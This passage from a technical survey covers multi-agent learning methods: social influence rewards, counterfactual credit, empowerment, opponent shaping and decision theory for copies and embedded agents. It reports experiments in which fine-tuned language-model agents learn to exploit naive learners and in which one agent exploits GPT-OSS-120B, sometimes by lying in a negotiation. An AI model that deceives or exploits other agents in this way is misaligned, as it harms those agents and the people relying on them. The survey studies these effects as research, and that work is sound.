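An agent without access to B's network has to learn a model of B from experience. Jaques and colleagues use a causal diagram to show that this can work too, if the model accounts for what A observed and remembered when it acted, because only these can link A's action to earlier events. When A compares only cases in which it heard the alert, the alert can't explain a link between its route and B's. A must also sometimes act differently in the same situation so that it can compare the effects of different actions.

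So the second view does not do away with causal graphs. It replaces a detailed graph of one system with a generic one, in which observations lead to actions and actions lead to new observations. The learned model is also only as current as the policies it was fitted to. If B's operator retrains B, A has to learn B's responses again. (Opponent shaping, in which an agent tries to affect how others learn, starts from this fact.)

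### Three early experiments

Jaques and colleagues tested the bonus in two games with five agents each, where each apple is worth one point. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clean a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more apples remain, so picking too many destroys the supply. In both games, each agent does better in the short run by leaving the sacrifice to others.

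In the basic influence experiment, only some agents received the influence bonus, and they moved first so that influence could run only one way. In each game, the groups with these influencers collected more apples than agents using A3C, a standard learning algorithm, and more than agents that could see one another's actions but received no bonus. In one Cleanup run, the influencer learned to stand still unless it was going for an apple, so a neighbour with a narrower view could tell from its movements that an apple had appeared. However, the best Cleanup setting also gave a bonus to the agents being influenced, so that result does not show what rewarding the influencers alone would achieve.

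Each agent could also send a message, one of a few symbols, at every step. The part of the network that chose messages received the influence bonus, while the part that chose movements learned only from apples and fines. These agents did better for most of training than agents whose messages earned no bonus. In Cleanup, the best setting trained the message part on influence alone.

In the third experiment, each agent learned to predict the others' next actions and used its predictions to calculate its own bonus for influence. It counted influence only on agents it could see, since its predictions about the rest were less reliable. A comparison group that learned to make the same predictions but received no bonus collected less reward.

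The final group rewards were:

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a model of others | 392 | 588 |

Inequity aversion, an earlier method, penalises agents for earning much more or less than the group, so agents must see one another's rewards. Each version of the influence bonus outperformed it in one game and did worse in the other. The third version is the most relevant to agents from different developers because it needs neither the other agents' rewards nor their networks, but it performed the worst of the three in Harvest.

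### Counterfactual credit for a team's reward

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) had already used a similar comparison to estimate how much each agent contributes to a shared team reward, which is hard to determine from the reward alone. The paper's method, COMA, trains a network to estimate the team's future reward from everyone's current actions. For one agent at a time, it estimates the reward for each action that agent could take while keeping the others' actions fixed, then averages these estimates, weighted by how likely the agent's policy is to choose each action. The agent's credit is the estimate for its actual action minus this average. For example, suppose agent A chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the team can expect 10 points after the action A took and 4 after the other. The average is 7, so A's credit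 is 3.

In four StarCraft battle scenarios, COMA's average win rate was 4 to 10 percentage points higher than the next best learning method's. In the hardest scenario it won 47% of battles, while a simple hand-written rule won 63%.

COMA scores an action by its effect on the team's reward, whether or not it changes what teammates do. An agent that defeats an enemy alone can earn as much credit as one that sets up a teammate to do it. Later measures, such as agent-specific effects, are meant to separate these two cases. The influence bonus, by contrast, measures changes in teammates' behaviour but not whether those changes help.

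### Effects that take several steps

The social influence reward measures only an agent's effect on the other agent's next action, but many useful effects take longer. A predator that steps aside may not change its teammate's next move, yet may let the teammate reach a better position three moves later.

In *MAGIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to capture these delayed effects. They replace one agent's action with 64 alternatives, while keeping the situation and the other agents' current actions the same. A learned model of the environment then predicts the three steps that follow the real action and each alternative. After the first step, every agent follows its current policy, so teammates can respond to the change. MAGIC scores the action by the average distance between teammates' predicted features, such as position and health, after the real action and after the alternatives.

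The agent's bonus is the score multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1, which is higher when the team is doing better than expected. The agent receives this bonus only during training, and afterwards the agents act without the model or the gate.

In Predator Prey, a simulated chase, MAGIC reached an average return of 57.6. The same learning algorithm reached 34.1 with no influence bonus, 42.9 with the reward from Jaques and colleagues, and 45.4 with SCIC, a more recent method that measures causal influence one step ahead. Across three such tasks, MAGIC's average gain over SCIC was 26.9%. This average slightly overstates MAGIC's advantage, because the largest gain, 36.4%, is a change from −1.1 to −0.7. On six StarCraft maps, MAGIC won 86.0% of battles on average, compared with 78.1% for SCIC and 73.3% for the underlying algorithm alone.

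Looking further ahead helps only while the model's predictions are accurate enough. On three of the StarCraft maps, the average win rate rose from 82.5% with one step to 88.8% with three, then fell to 74.7% with eight and 68.2% with ten. The last two are below the 75.6% the algorithm achieved without an influence bonus. By ten steps, the predictions were no better than chance at distinguishing actions with large effects from actions with small ones.

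MAGIC also needs the full state of the game and every agent's current policy during training. A developer that trains a whole team has both, but an agent that meets other companies' agents usually does not.

### Influence that does no good

An agent can greatly change another's behaviour without helping it. A robot that blocks a corridor forces its neighbour to take a detour, and earns the social influence reward for doing so. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents may find uncooperative ways to influence each other. In one of their tests, an agent could free another from a box or ignore it and eat apples. It opened the box in 88% of runs with the influence reward and never without it. But the agent was rewarded for changing the other's behaviour, not for any benefit to it, so trapping a free agent could earn the reward too.

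They reply that influence through messages should help the listener, because the listener learns only from its own reward and will learn to ignore messages that do not help it. Agents that were more influenced by messages did earn more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. These correlations are weak evidence because they come from 100 training runs with different settings, and settings that made learning easier could have raised both influence and reward. The argument also assumes repeated contact. A liar loses influence over time, as the paper notes, but a listener that meets a speaker only once has no chance to learn to ignore it.

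The gate in MAGIC addresses harm more directly. Removing it lowered the Predator Prey return from 57.6 to 47.3. When Yu and colleagues added severe random noise to the agents' movements, MAGIC scored 14.2 without the gate and 22.8 with it, compared with 21.4 for the algorithm with no influence bonus. So rewarding influence indiscriminately can be worse than not rewarding it at all, and under this noise MAGIC with the gate did only about as well as the algorithm with no bonus.

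But the gate filters the bonus only coarsely. All agents share the same gate value at each moment, so an agent that gets in a teammate's way can still collect a bonus if the rest of the team is doing well. Yu and colleagues tried giving each agent its own gate, but this did no better than the shared one. The gate also never turns the bonus into a penalty. When the team's result is one standard deviation worse than average, the gate still lets through 27% of the score.

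Other researchers turn the bonus into a penalty when influence is harmful. *PIMAEX* (2025) multiplies A's influence on B by B's reward, so A shares in B's losses as well as B's gains. This comes closest to measuring whether influence is good for its target, but it requires A to see B's reward, a requirement that Jaques and colleagues designed their method to avoid.

*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) instead scores A's influence by its effect on the team. It measures how much A's action raised or lowered the log-probability of B's actual response, then multiplies that change by how much better or worse the response was for the team than B's usual choice. In the signalling example, suppose A signals, B acts, and this leaves the team 2 points worse off than B's usual choice would have. The signal raised the probability of B's action from an average of 0.5 to 0.9, so A's score is ln(0.9 / 0.5)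 × (−2) ≈ −1.18. The original influence bonus would still be +0.37.

CARGO was tested on simulated vehicles merging onto a motorway. In heavy traffic, all the vehicles on the ramp merged without a crash in 31.00% of runs, compared with 18.67% for the best alternative, and the crash rate was 56% lower than the safest alternative's. CARGO also includes separate safety constraints, so these comparisons do not show how much the signed bonus contributed.

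Confounding is a practical problem here too, because a car may slow down either to let another in or because both are approaching the same queue. CARGO is designed to infer such shared conditions from recent traffic. Teng and colleagues state that the result measures causal influence only if nothing else links one car's action to the other's response, given these inferred conditions and what the other car observes. If the model misses a common cause, it can attribute influence to a car that the car does not have, as in the delivery robots' case.

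The gate and CARGO also depend on the agents having a common goal. Two rival trading programs, for example, have no team reward that could be used to judge their influence on each other.

### Control over one's own future

Another option is to reward each agent for how much its actions can affect its own future, rather than for influencing others. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) does this by having each agent maximise its empowerment, the highest mutual information it could achieve between its sequence of actions and its later state. If an agent can reliably bring about any of four distinguishable outcomes, its empowerment is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. If interference from others means it can choose between two pairs of these outcomes but not within a pair, its empowerment falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

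In this framework, each agent treats the others' actions as noise to work around. It finds the best way to control its own future given what the others are doing, and the method repeats this step until the agents reach a Nash equilibrium. The method starts from known equations of motion, so it avoids the errors of a learned model but cannot be used where the equations are unknown.

Agents that don't seek influence can still do harm. Shah and colleagues joined two powered pendulums with an elastic cord and let each maximise its own control. When their motors were similar in strength, both could swing upright together. When one was much stronger, it tended to reach the top and hold the other down. In a simulated flock of 125 agents, those following the usual rule of aligning with their neighbours ended up flying the same way and gradually lost control over their own direction. Agents that maximised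 empowerment kept more control by splitting into two streams flying in opposite directions.

An agent can also maximise another agent's empowerment. When the right-hand pendulum did this for the left-hand one, the left-hand pendulum could reach the top even with motors too weak to get it there alone. But helping one agent can leave others with less control. When 100 flock members all maximised the empowerment of a single leader, the leader gained control over its direction and the rest gave up control over theirs.

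*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines the same problem for AI assistants in grid-based test environments. An assistant that serves one user may reduce a bystander's ability to reach the states the bystander wants. The assistant often cannot know which states those are, so a penalty based on the bystander's reward, as in *PIMAEX*, is not available. The harm can still be detected by checking whether the bystander's empowerment is lower than it would be under a reference assistant.

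## The second view extended: influence how other agents learn

The social influence reward treats the other agent's current policy as fixed, but many agents keep learning. If robot B's operator retrains it every night on the day's log, what robot A does today also affects the policy B will have tomorrow. A might refuse to yield in a corridor, even though it loses some time, because B will learn from the log to yield.

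Opponent shaping means choosing one's behaviour for its effect on how another agent learns. The "opponent" can be any other agent, including a partner. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea to multi-agent reinforcement learning with a method called LOLA. Most later methods are attempts to fix LOLA's weaknesses.

### Looking one learning step ahead

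Suppose a list of numbers, its parameters, describes each agent's policy: θ1 for agent 1 and θ2 for agent 2. V1(θ1, θ2) is agent 1's expected return, meaning its total future reward with later rewards counting for less. A naive learner treats the other agent's policy as fixed. After each batch of play, it moves its own parameters a small step in the direction that raises its own return fastest, which is the gradient:

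θ1 ← θ1 + δ ∇₁V1

Here ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ1, and δ sets the size of the step.

LOLA takes into account that agent 2 is about to learn as well. If agent 2 is a naive learner with learning rate η, its parameters will change by Δθ2 = η ∇₂V2. Agent 1 therefore evaluates its return after that change, V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2). For a small step, this is approximately:

V1 + (Δθ2)ᵀ ∇₂V1

The second term is what agent 1 stands to gain or lose from agent 2's learning. What agent 2 learns depends on how agent 1 behaves, so Δθ2 is itself a function of θ1. Agent 1 can differentiate through agent 2's step, which means working out how a small change in θ1 would change what agent 2 learns. This gives the LOLA update:

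θ1 ← θ1 + δ [∇₁V1 + η (∇₂V1)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V2]

The added term is the product of agent 2's learning rate, agent 1's gain from a change in agent 2's policy, and the effect of agent 1's policy on the direction in which agent 2 learns. If any of these is zero, agent 1 has no reason to shape. (The full derivative has one more term, for the way ∇₂V1 changes with θ1. Foerster and colleagues drop it because it has nothing to do with shaping.)

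A hypothetical example with one parameter each shows the update at work. Agent 1 sets a, agent 2 sets b, and their returns are:

V1 = ab − a²/2

V2 = −(b − a)²/2

Suppose agent 1 chooses a and agent 2 chooses b, with both starting at 1. Agent 2 does best when b matches a, and agent 1 benefits from a higher b. Agent 1's ordinary gradient is b − a = 0 and agent 2's is a − b = 0, so two naive learners would stay there. If agent 1 instead uses LOLA and agent 2 learns at rate 0.1, agent 1 also accounts for how a affects agent 2's learning. Raising b by one unit increases agent 1's return by a = 1, and raising a by one unit increases agent 2's gradient by 1. The shaping gradient is therefore 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1, and agent 1 raises a to increase b.

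With a step size of 0.1, a rises to 1.01. Agent 1's return first dips from 0.5 to 0.49995, because b is still 1. Agent 2 then moves b to 1.001, and agent 1's return rises to about 0.501. If both agents keep updating this way, a and b grow without limit, with b about 5% below a. Agent 2 began at its best possible return, 0, and does worse from then on.

### Tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

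Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a prisoner's dilemma that repeats indefinitely, with agents that remember the previous round. Each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3.

Two naive learners mostly learned to defect and averaged −1.98 per round, while two LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents' play matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the naive learners. A tit-for-tat agent cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last move, which makes it profitable for the other agent to learn to cooperate. A naive learner ignores the benefit of influencing the other agent in this way because that benefit comes only through the other agent's next update.

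Those figures come from agents that knew each other's parameters and could calculate every gradient exactly. When they had to estimate the gradients from sampled play, the average fell to −1.17. The drop was larger in the Coin Game, where two agents collect coins on a small grid and each loses two points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents that knew each other's parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to infer the other's policy from its behaviour, but they still did better than the naive learners, who took coins of either colour indiscriminately.

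### From one step to a whole course of learning

LOLA looks only one step ahead, although the benefit of influencing another agent's learning may take many updates to appear. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi et al., 2022) treats the other agent's whole course of learning as a larger game. In its method, M-FOS, each move in the larger game is the shaping agent's choice of a policy for the next episode. The other agent plays that episode and learns from it, and then the shaping agent chooses again. The shaping agent learns by trial and error which sequences of policies bring it the most reward across 100 such updates. It needs no formula for how the other agent learns, though in the simplest games it observes the other agent's current policy.

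In the same prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which got −2.14. LOLA had scored −1.30 to −1.52. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating. It then alternated between defecting and an extortionate policy, under which cooperating still benefits the other agent but benefits M-FOS more. The naive learner adapted too slowly to keep up and scored lower than it would have by always defecting.

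M-FOS also beat LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, when Lu and colleagues trained it with a genetic algorithm. When they trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the two scored almost the same, at −1.03 and −1.02. Two M-FOS agents that trained first against naive learners and then increasingly against each other reached −1.01, almost full cooperation.

### Shaping between language models

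*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this approach to language models. In the experiments, both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, fine-tuned separately with PPO. Each player received a description of the game and chose a move by producing a single token.

Training ran in trials of five episodes, with 20 rounds in each. The naive player saw only the last round and updated its weights after every episode. The shaper also saw a running count of how often each combination of moves had occurred, and it updated only at the end of a trial. It therefore learned from rewards that included the results of the other player's updates. After training, each pair played 100 games, with these average rewards per round over five or ten training runs:

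| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper's payoff changed | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The first three games tested exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper nearly quadrupled its reward by teaching its opponent to keep cooperating while the shaper defected. The shaper cut its own cooperation sharply at first, held it steady long enough to keep the opponent cooperating, then slowly reduced it to zero. The result barely changed when the opponent started out less cooperative. The shaper's extra information did not explain the result, since giving a naive learner a summary of past play did not produce shaping.

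However, the opponent could have guaranteed at least 1 per round by always defecting. In matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, it could have guaranteed an average of 0 by choosing at random. A learner that kept trying other moves would have good reason to abandon the policies it ended up with. The scores therefore reflect the naive learner's weakness as well as the shaper's strength.

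In Chicken, each player wants to drive straight while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. Two naive learners always settled on one player swerving, but which one varied between runs. The shaper drove straight early in training, so its opponent learned to swerve. Swerving is the best response to a player that drives straight, so more exploration would not have helped the opponent much.

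The last two rows concern cooperation. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they hunt stag together, but hunting hare is safer. Naive pairs settled on hare in 90% of runs, while every run with a shaper reached stag. The cooperative prisoner's dilemma is weaker evidence, because Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs to make mutual cooperation its best outcome. With the ordinary payoffs, the shaper exploited the other player. Evidently, a shaper can teach a selfish learner to cooperate when the shaper's own payoffs favor cooperation.

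### What a shaper has to know

LOLA depends on correct assumptions about the other agent's learning. In the two-variable example, suppose agent 2 has stopped learning and b stays at 1, but agent 1 still assumes a learning rate of 0.1. Agent 1 will raise a until its ordinary gradient, 1 − a, cancels the shaping term, 0.1a. That happens at a ≈ 1.11, where its return is about 0.494 instead of the 0.5 it would get without the shaping term. *COLA (2022)* points out the more general problem that LOLA's prediction is inconsistent whenever the other agent isn't a naive learner.

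Model-free methods learn through practice instead of relying on the assumption, but they still need suitable opponents to practise against. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DUOS, a method that reduces what the shaper needs once it is deployed. DUOS trains a neural network to serve as the agent's learning rule. After each 20-round match, the network takes the agent's own payoffs and the record of play as input, and outputs changes to the agent's policy. It never receives the other agent's parameters, policy, rewards or learning rule.

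DUOS had the highest average score in a tournament across five games. It scored 0.815 on a scale where the best entrant in each game gets 1 and the worst gets 0. SHAPER, a model-free method descended from M-FOS, scored 0.713, M-FOS scored 0.614 and the naive learner scored 0.391. In two of the games, Chicken and the stag hunt, DUOS used a rule it had learned only on the prisoner's dilemma.

But DUOS did not have this advantage in the Coin Game, the most complex of the five games. The rule it learned there was almost identical to ordinary reinforcement learning, so it was not shaping, and it came third of five. Lee and colleagues suspect that the form of rule they used for that game was too restrictive.

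### When both agents shape

When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the danger with two riders who face opposite ways on a tandem. They pedal with forces x and y, which should roughly cancel, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Rider 1 tries to minimise (x + y)² − 2x, and rider 2 (x + y)² − 2y.

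Naive learners settle where x + y = 1, with an average loss of 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, LOLA agents settle where x + y = 4/3, with an average loss of 4/9. Each pedals harder because it expects the other to learn to ease off. The same mistake can be disastrous in Chicken. In the version Lu and colleagues used, each player receives −100 for a crash, and two LOLA agents averaged −85.96.

Letcher and colleagues' solution reduces the shaping term when it conflicts with a more cautious update based on predicting the other agent's next step without trying to change it. It also reduces the term near points where both agents' ordinary gradients vanish. Their agents reached an average loss of 0 on the tandem and still mostly learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma.

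More recent work suggests that mutual shaping can even be the reason agents cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. The agents weren't told which opponent they faced, so they had to work it out during the game and adapt without any change to their weights. This is in-context learning, which language models also do.

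Their ability to adapt made these agents exploitable. Weis and colleagues froze one such agent's weights and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. But when they trained two extortionate agents against each other, the agents pushed each other into cooperating. Agents that met no fixed strategies in training, or that had information about who they were facing, returned to mutual defection.

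So freezing an agent's weights does not protect it from shaping if it can still adapt within a conversation. However, Weis and colleagues' evidence for the cooperative outcome comes from small networks playing one game, and both agents had to be capable of extortion.

### Exploitation and reciprocity

Nothing in the LOLA update favours outcomes that are good for the other agent. One answer is to train agents that reciprocate, so that others gain nothing by exploiting them. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, do this with Advantage Alignment, a shaping method first designed for small networks. An action's advantage is how much better it is for an agent than that agent's average action in the same situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent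 1's advantage at time t, A1ₜ, with:

A1ₜ + βγ A2ₜ Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} A1ₖ

Here β sets the strength of shaping, γ discounts over time, and the sum measures how well agent 1 has done recently. Suppose β and γ are both 1, and a generous action has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +1 for agent 2. If agent 1's recent advantages add up to 2, the total is −1 + 2 = 1, and the action becomes more likely. If they add up to −2, the total is −1 − 2 = −3, and the action becomes less likely. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping (2026)* gives the version for more than two agents, with a shaping term for each of the other agents.

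Piche and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment. In one test, a negotiation game, two agents exchange messages and then divide coins that are usually worth more to one of them. Pairs trained by ordinary reinforcement learning earned 27.5 each per round, while Advantage Alignment pairs averaged 41.6. Against the greedy agents, Advantage Alignment agents earned 26.2 and their opponents 30.0. Agents trained to maximise the joint reward did much worse against greedy agents, earning 17.5 while their opponents earned 50.6.

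A new agent trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate with it. An agent trained the same way against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit it, sometimes by lying about which of them valued the coins more.

The method requires every agent's advantages during training, which competing developers are unlikely to share. Two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play. The trained agents also somewhat exploited unconditional cooperators in the negotiation game, taking 44.9 and leaving them 37.1.

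DUOS shows the same mixture more starkly, exploiting naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma but cooperating with copies of itself in 93.4% of rounds. Part of that cooperation comes from the training objective, because Lee and colleagues credited each copy with the average of both copies' returns. So the result is not evidence that purely selfish shapers would learn to cooperate.

### An effect on a policy, without a graph

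A causal game would represent shaping with an arrow between the two agents' mechanism variables. LOLA needs no diagram, but its factor ∇₁∇₂V2 measures a similar dependence, that of agent 2's learning direction on agent 1's policy. LOLA still relies on a causal model, which consists of agent 2's return and learning rule. Model-free shapers don't use such a model, and instead vary their own policies and learn from the results.

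An agent can also influence others through their beliefs rather than through policy parameters. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping (2026)* traces how an agent's behaviour changes those beliefs over several steps. In games with hidden roles, though, its results depend heavily on how well the agent estimates future reward.

Shaping also avoids the loop between policies that made the job-market game hard to predict. A shaper's policy in one episode affects the other agent's policy in the next, so the causal arrows run forward in time. How the agents learn determines which equilibrium they reach.

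A drawback of model-free shaping is that it covers only the kinds of learner the shaper has practised on, whereas a causal game can also predict responses to changes that nobody has tried, such as the university lottery.

Lee and colleagues tested whether DUOS affects what another agent learns. By the end of 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. They then replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, and the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The replay is an intervention on DUOS's policy, and it indicates that the naive learner cooperated because of how that policy changed over time, not because of the policy DUOS ended with.

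## The third view: an agent's choice is tied to what others predict and choose

Lee and colleagues could fix DUOS's policy and replay the matches because they were outside the game. An agent that is still deciding is not. Its own program will produce its choice, and other agents may have copied that program, read it or learned to predict it.

On the third view, such an agent makes a mistake if it evaluates its options with the do-operator, which cuts every link to other agents that runs through the agent's own program. The agent may depend on those links for most of what it knows about how the others will behave.

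### Two copies of one program

Suppose two copies of a program play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They cannot communicate, and each knows that the other is an exact copy. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each copy cares only about its own payoff.

Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best expected effects. Neither copy can affect the other, so each treats the probability c that the other cooperates as fixed. The expected payoff is 3c for cooperating and 5c + (1 − c) = 1 + 4c for defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + c whatever c is, so both copies defect and each get 1.

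Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. If the copies are deterministic and have the same information, they will make the same choice, so cooperating is evidence of a payoff of 3 and defecting is evidence of a payoff of 1. Copies that follow the theory therefore both cooperate.

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, treats the choice as the output of a function that may be running in several places. It recommends the output that would have the best results everywhere the function runs, which here is also to cooperate.

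The causal graph is a fork, like the one for the two delivery robots:

first copy's choice ← program → second copy's choice

Cutting the arrow into robot A's route was right because an engineer had taken over the controls, but nobody takes over the copy. Also, a robot that has heard the alert learns nothing more about its neighbour from its own choice of route. Unlike the alert, the program's output isn't available to a copy until it has finished deciding.

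Evidential and functional decision theory agree about copies but disagree in some other cases. In one version of Pearl's gene example, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes. For someone who can't tell whether they have the gene, smoking would be evidence that they do, so evidential decision theory (in its simplest form) advises against it. Causal and functional decision theory advise someone who enjoys smoking to smoke, since smoking does no harm and the gene is not a copy of their decision procedure.

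Suppose a lender simulates a borrower's program and lends only if the simulated borrower repays. Once the real borrower has the money, it gains nothing more by repaying. Only functional decision theory recommends repaying, because the function that makes the real borrower's choice also made the simulated borrower's choice. A lender that predicts well would therefore lend only to a borrower that follows functional decision theory.

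| Case | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Harmless smoking, unknown gene | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |
| Loan already received | Keep the money | Keep the money | Repay |

A difficulty with functional decision theory is that it has to say what would follow from something logically impossible. A deterministic program that outputs "defect" could not have output "cooperate", but the theory has to say what would follow if it had. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that such counterfactuals don't yet have a precise mathematical definition.

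The evidential case for cooperation also depends on how likely the two choices are to match. If the other player makes the same choice with probability s, the expected payoff is 3s for cooperating and s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s for defecting. Cooperating is at least as good only if s is at least 5/7, or about 0.71.

Even exact copies can fall short of this if they choose at random. Suppose the program cooperates with probability 0.2 or 0.8, the copies don't know which, and each draws its own random numbers. They match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so an evidential reasoner would defect. If the copies knew the program's probability of cooperating, one copy's draw would be no evidence about the other's.

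### Players who might be noticed

Cooperation can also be reasonable between players who are nothing alike. Game theorists usually assume that players are opaque, so if one switches strategy, the others carry on as before. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013), by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, drops this assumption. A translucent player believes that if it switched strategy, the others might notice and switch too. They might detect the switch from a person's face or a program's logs.

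Suppose a player expects the other to cooperate, but thinks there is a probability p that the other would detect a switch to defection and defect too. Cooperating brings 3, and defecting brings p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p on average. So the player should cooperate if p is greater than 1/2, and the two choices are equally good if p is exactly 1/2. In the terms of the first view, p = 0 is like a secret change of policy and p = 1 like an announced one.

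This threshold is lower than the 5/7 for near copies because the player takes no risk by cooperating. It also depends on how much a player can gain by defecting. If defecting on a cooperator paid 3.1 instead of 5, a detection probability of 0.1 / 2.1, or about 5%, would be enough. Halpern and Pass note that even a small chance of detection can make it reasonable to use strategies that standard theory rules out.

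They also work out what players could do if everyone is rational, each player believes the others would stay rational even if that player switched strategies, everyone believes that the others believe this, and so on. The possible choices are the strategies that survive repeated deletion of minimax-dominated strategies. One strategy minimax-dominates another if its worst payoff is higher than the other's best. Defecting guarantees only 1 and cooperating can bring 3, so cooperation survives. Defection survives too, because it can bring 5. Translucency therefore permits cooperation without requiring it, and a player who expects the other to defect either way should still defect.

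A causal decision theorist can accept all of this, because the link between the two choices is an ordinary causal one. Switching produces a sign, which changes what the other player does.

### Agents that predict their own actions

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call an agent dualistic if it exists outside its environment and interacts with it only in set ways. One example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and plans optimally, but its own program is not part of any environment it considers.

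Meulemans and colleagues, a team at Google, put the agent inside the world it models. Each of its hypotheses is a "universe", which includes the agent's own policy as well as everything around it. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and it learns from both. After history h and action a, it predicts observation e as follows:

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ_λ w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a)

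Here λ is a universe, and w(λ | h, a) is the agent's belief in that universe after taking its own action into account. A causal version would use do(a) and update these beliefs only on observations. In the repeated games that Meulemans and colleagues study, players in any one universe choose independently of each other in each round. Their choices are linked only by the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in.

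The degree of functional similarity between the agent's policy π and its environment ν, which contains the other agents, is:

S = log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν))]

S is positive if the agent thinks a policy and an environment are more likely to occur together than if they were independent. Its average is the mutual information between policy and environment. The average social influence bonus is also a mutual information, but in that case A's action affects B's, while here neither agent has to affect the other. If S is zero for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like a dualistic agent.

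Meulemans and colleagues' main argument for conditioning on actions instead of intervening on them is that an intervention correctly describes an agent separate from the system it models, but nothing outside an embedded agent sets its action. Treating the action as an intervention would only make the agent ignore evidence. They also give two other reasons, one about the appeal of the result and one about convenience. Conditioning opens new routes to cooperation, and it matches the way language models and similar systems estimate conditional probabilities.

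A commenter in *embedded universal predictive intelligence*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, describes the theory as a mathematically rigorous, embedded form of evidential decision theory. The commenter also calls it "updateful", meaning that the agent acts on everything it has learned so far. Such an agent would therefore keep the money in the loan example.

### How copies could learn to cooperate

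Meulemans and colleagues show how this reasoning could produce cooperation between copies that don't know they are copies. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. The payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for defecting against a cooperator, who gets 0. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other having the same policy, and 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from a known range of policies.

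Let m be the probability that a policy from that range would have made the moves seen so far. Two independent agents would both have made them with probability m², and two copies with probability m. The belief that the other is a copy is therefore:

α / (α + (1 − α)m)

With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once this belief exceeds 1/2. In the hypothetical example below, α is 0.1, and half of the remaining policies drop out after each round of mutual defection.

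| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Belief that the other is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.31 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.47 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.64 | Cooperate |

From then on, both agents cooperate in every round. But if a fifth of the policies in the range always defect against a defector, m never falls below 0.2, the belief never rises above 0.36, and the same two agents defect forever.

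So the outcome depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α because the description of a universe with two identical agents is only about half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. This is a good argument for giving weight to exact copies, but it gives less support to cooperation between models from different developers, which may share some methods but not a whole program.

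### What the theorems establish

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what actually happens. Each agent also has beliefs about what would happen if it did something it never does, and experience cannot correct those. For example, two agents that always cooperate, each believing that if it defects, the other will too, are in such an equilibrium even in a single round.

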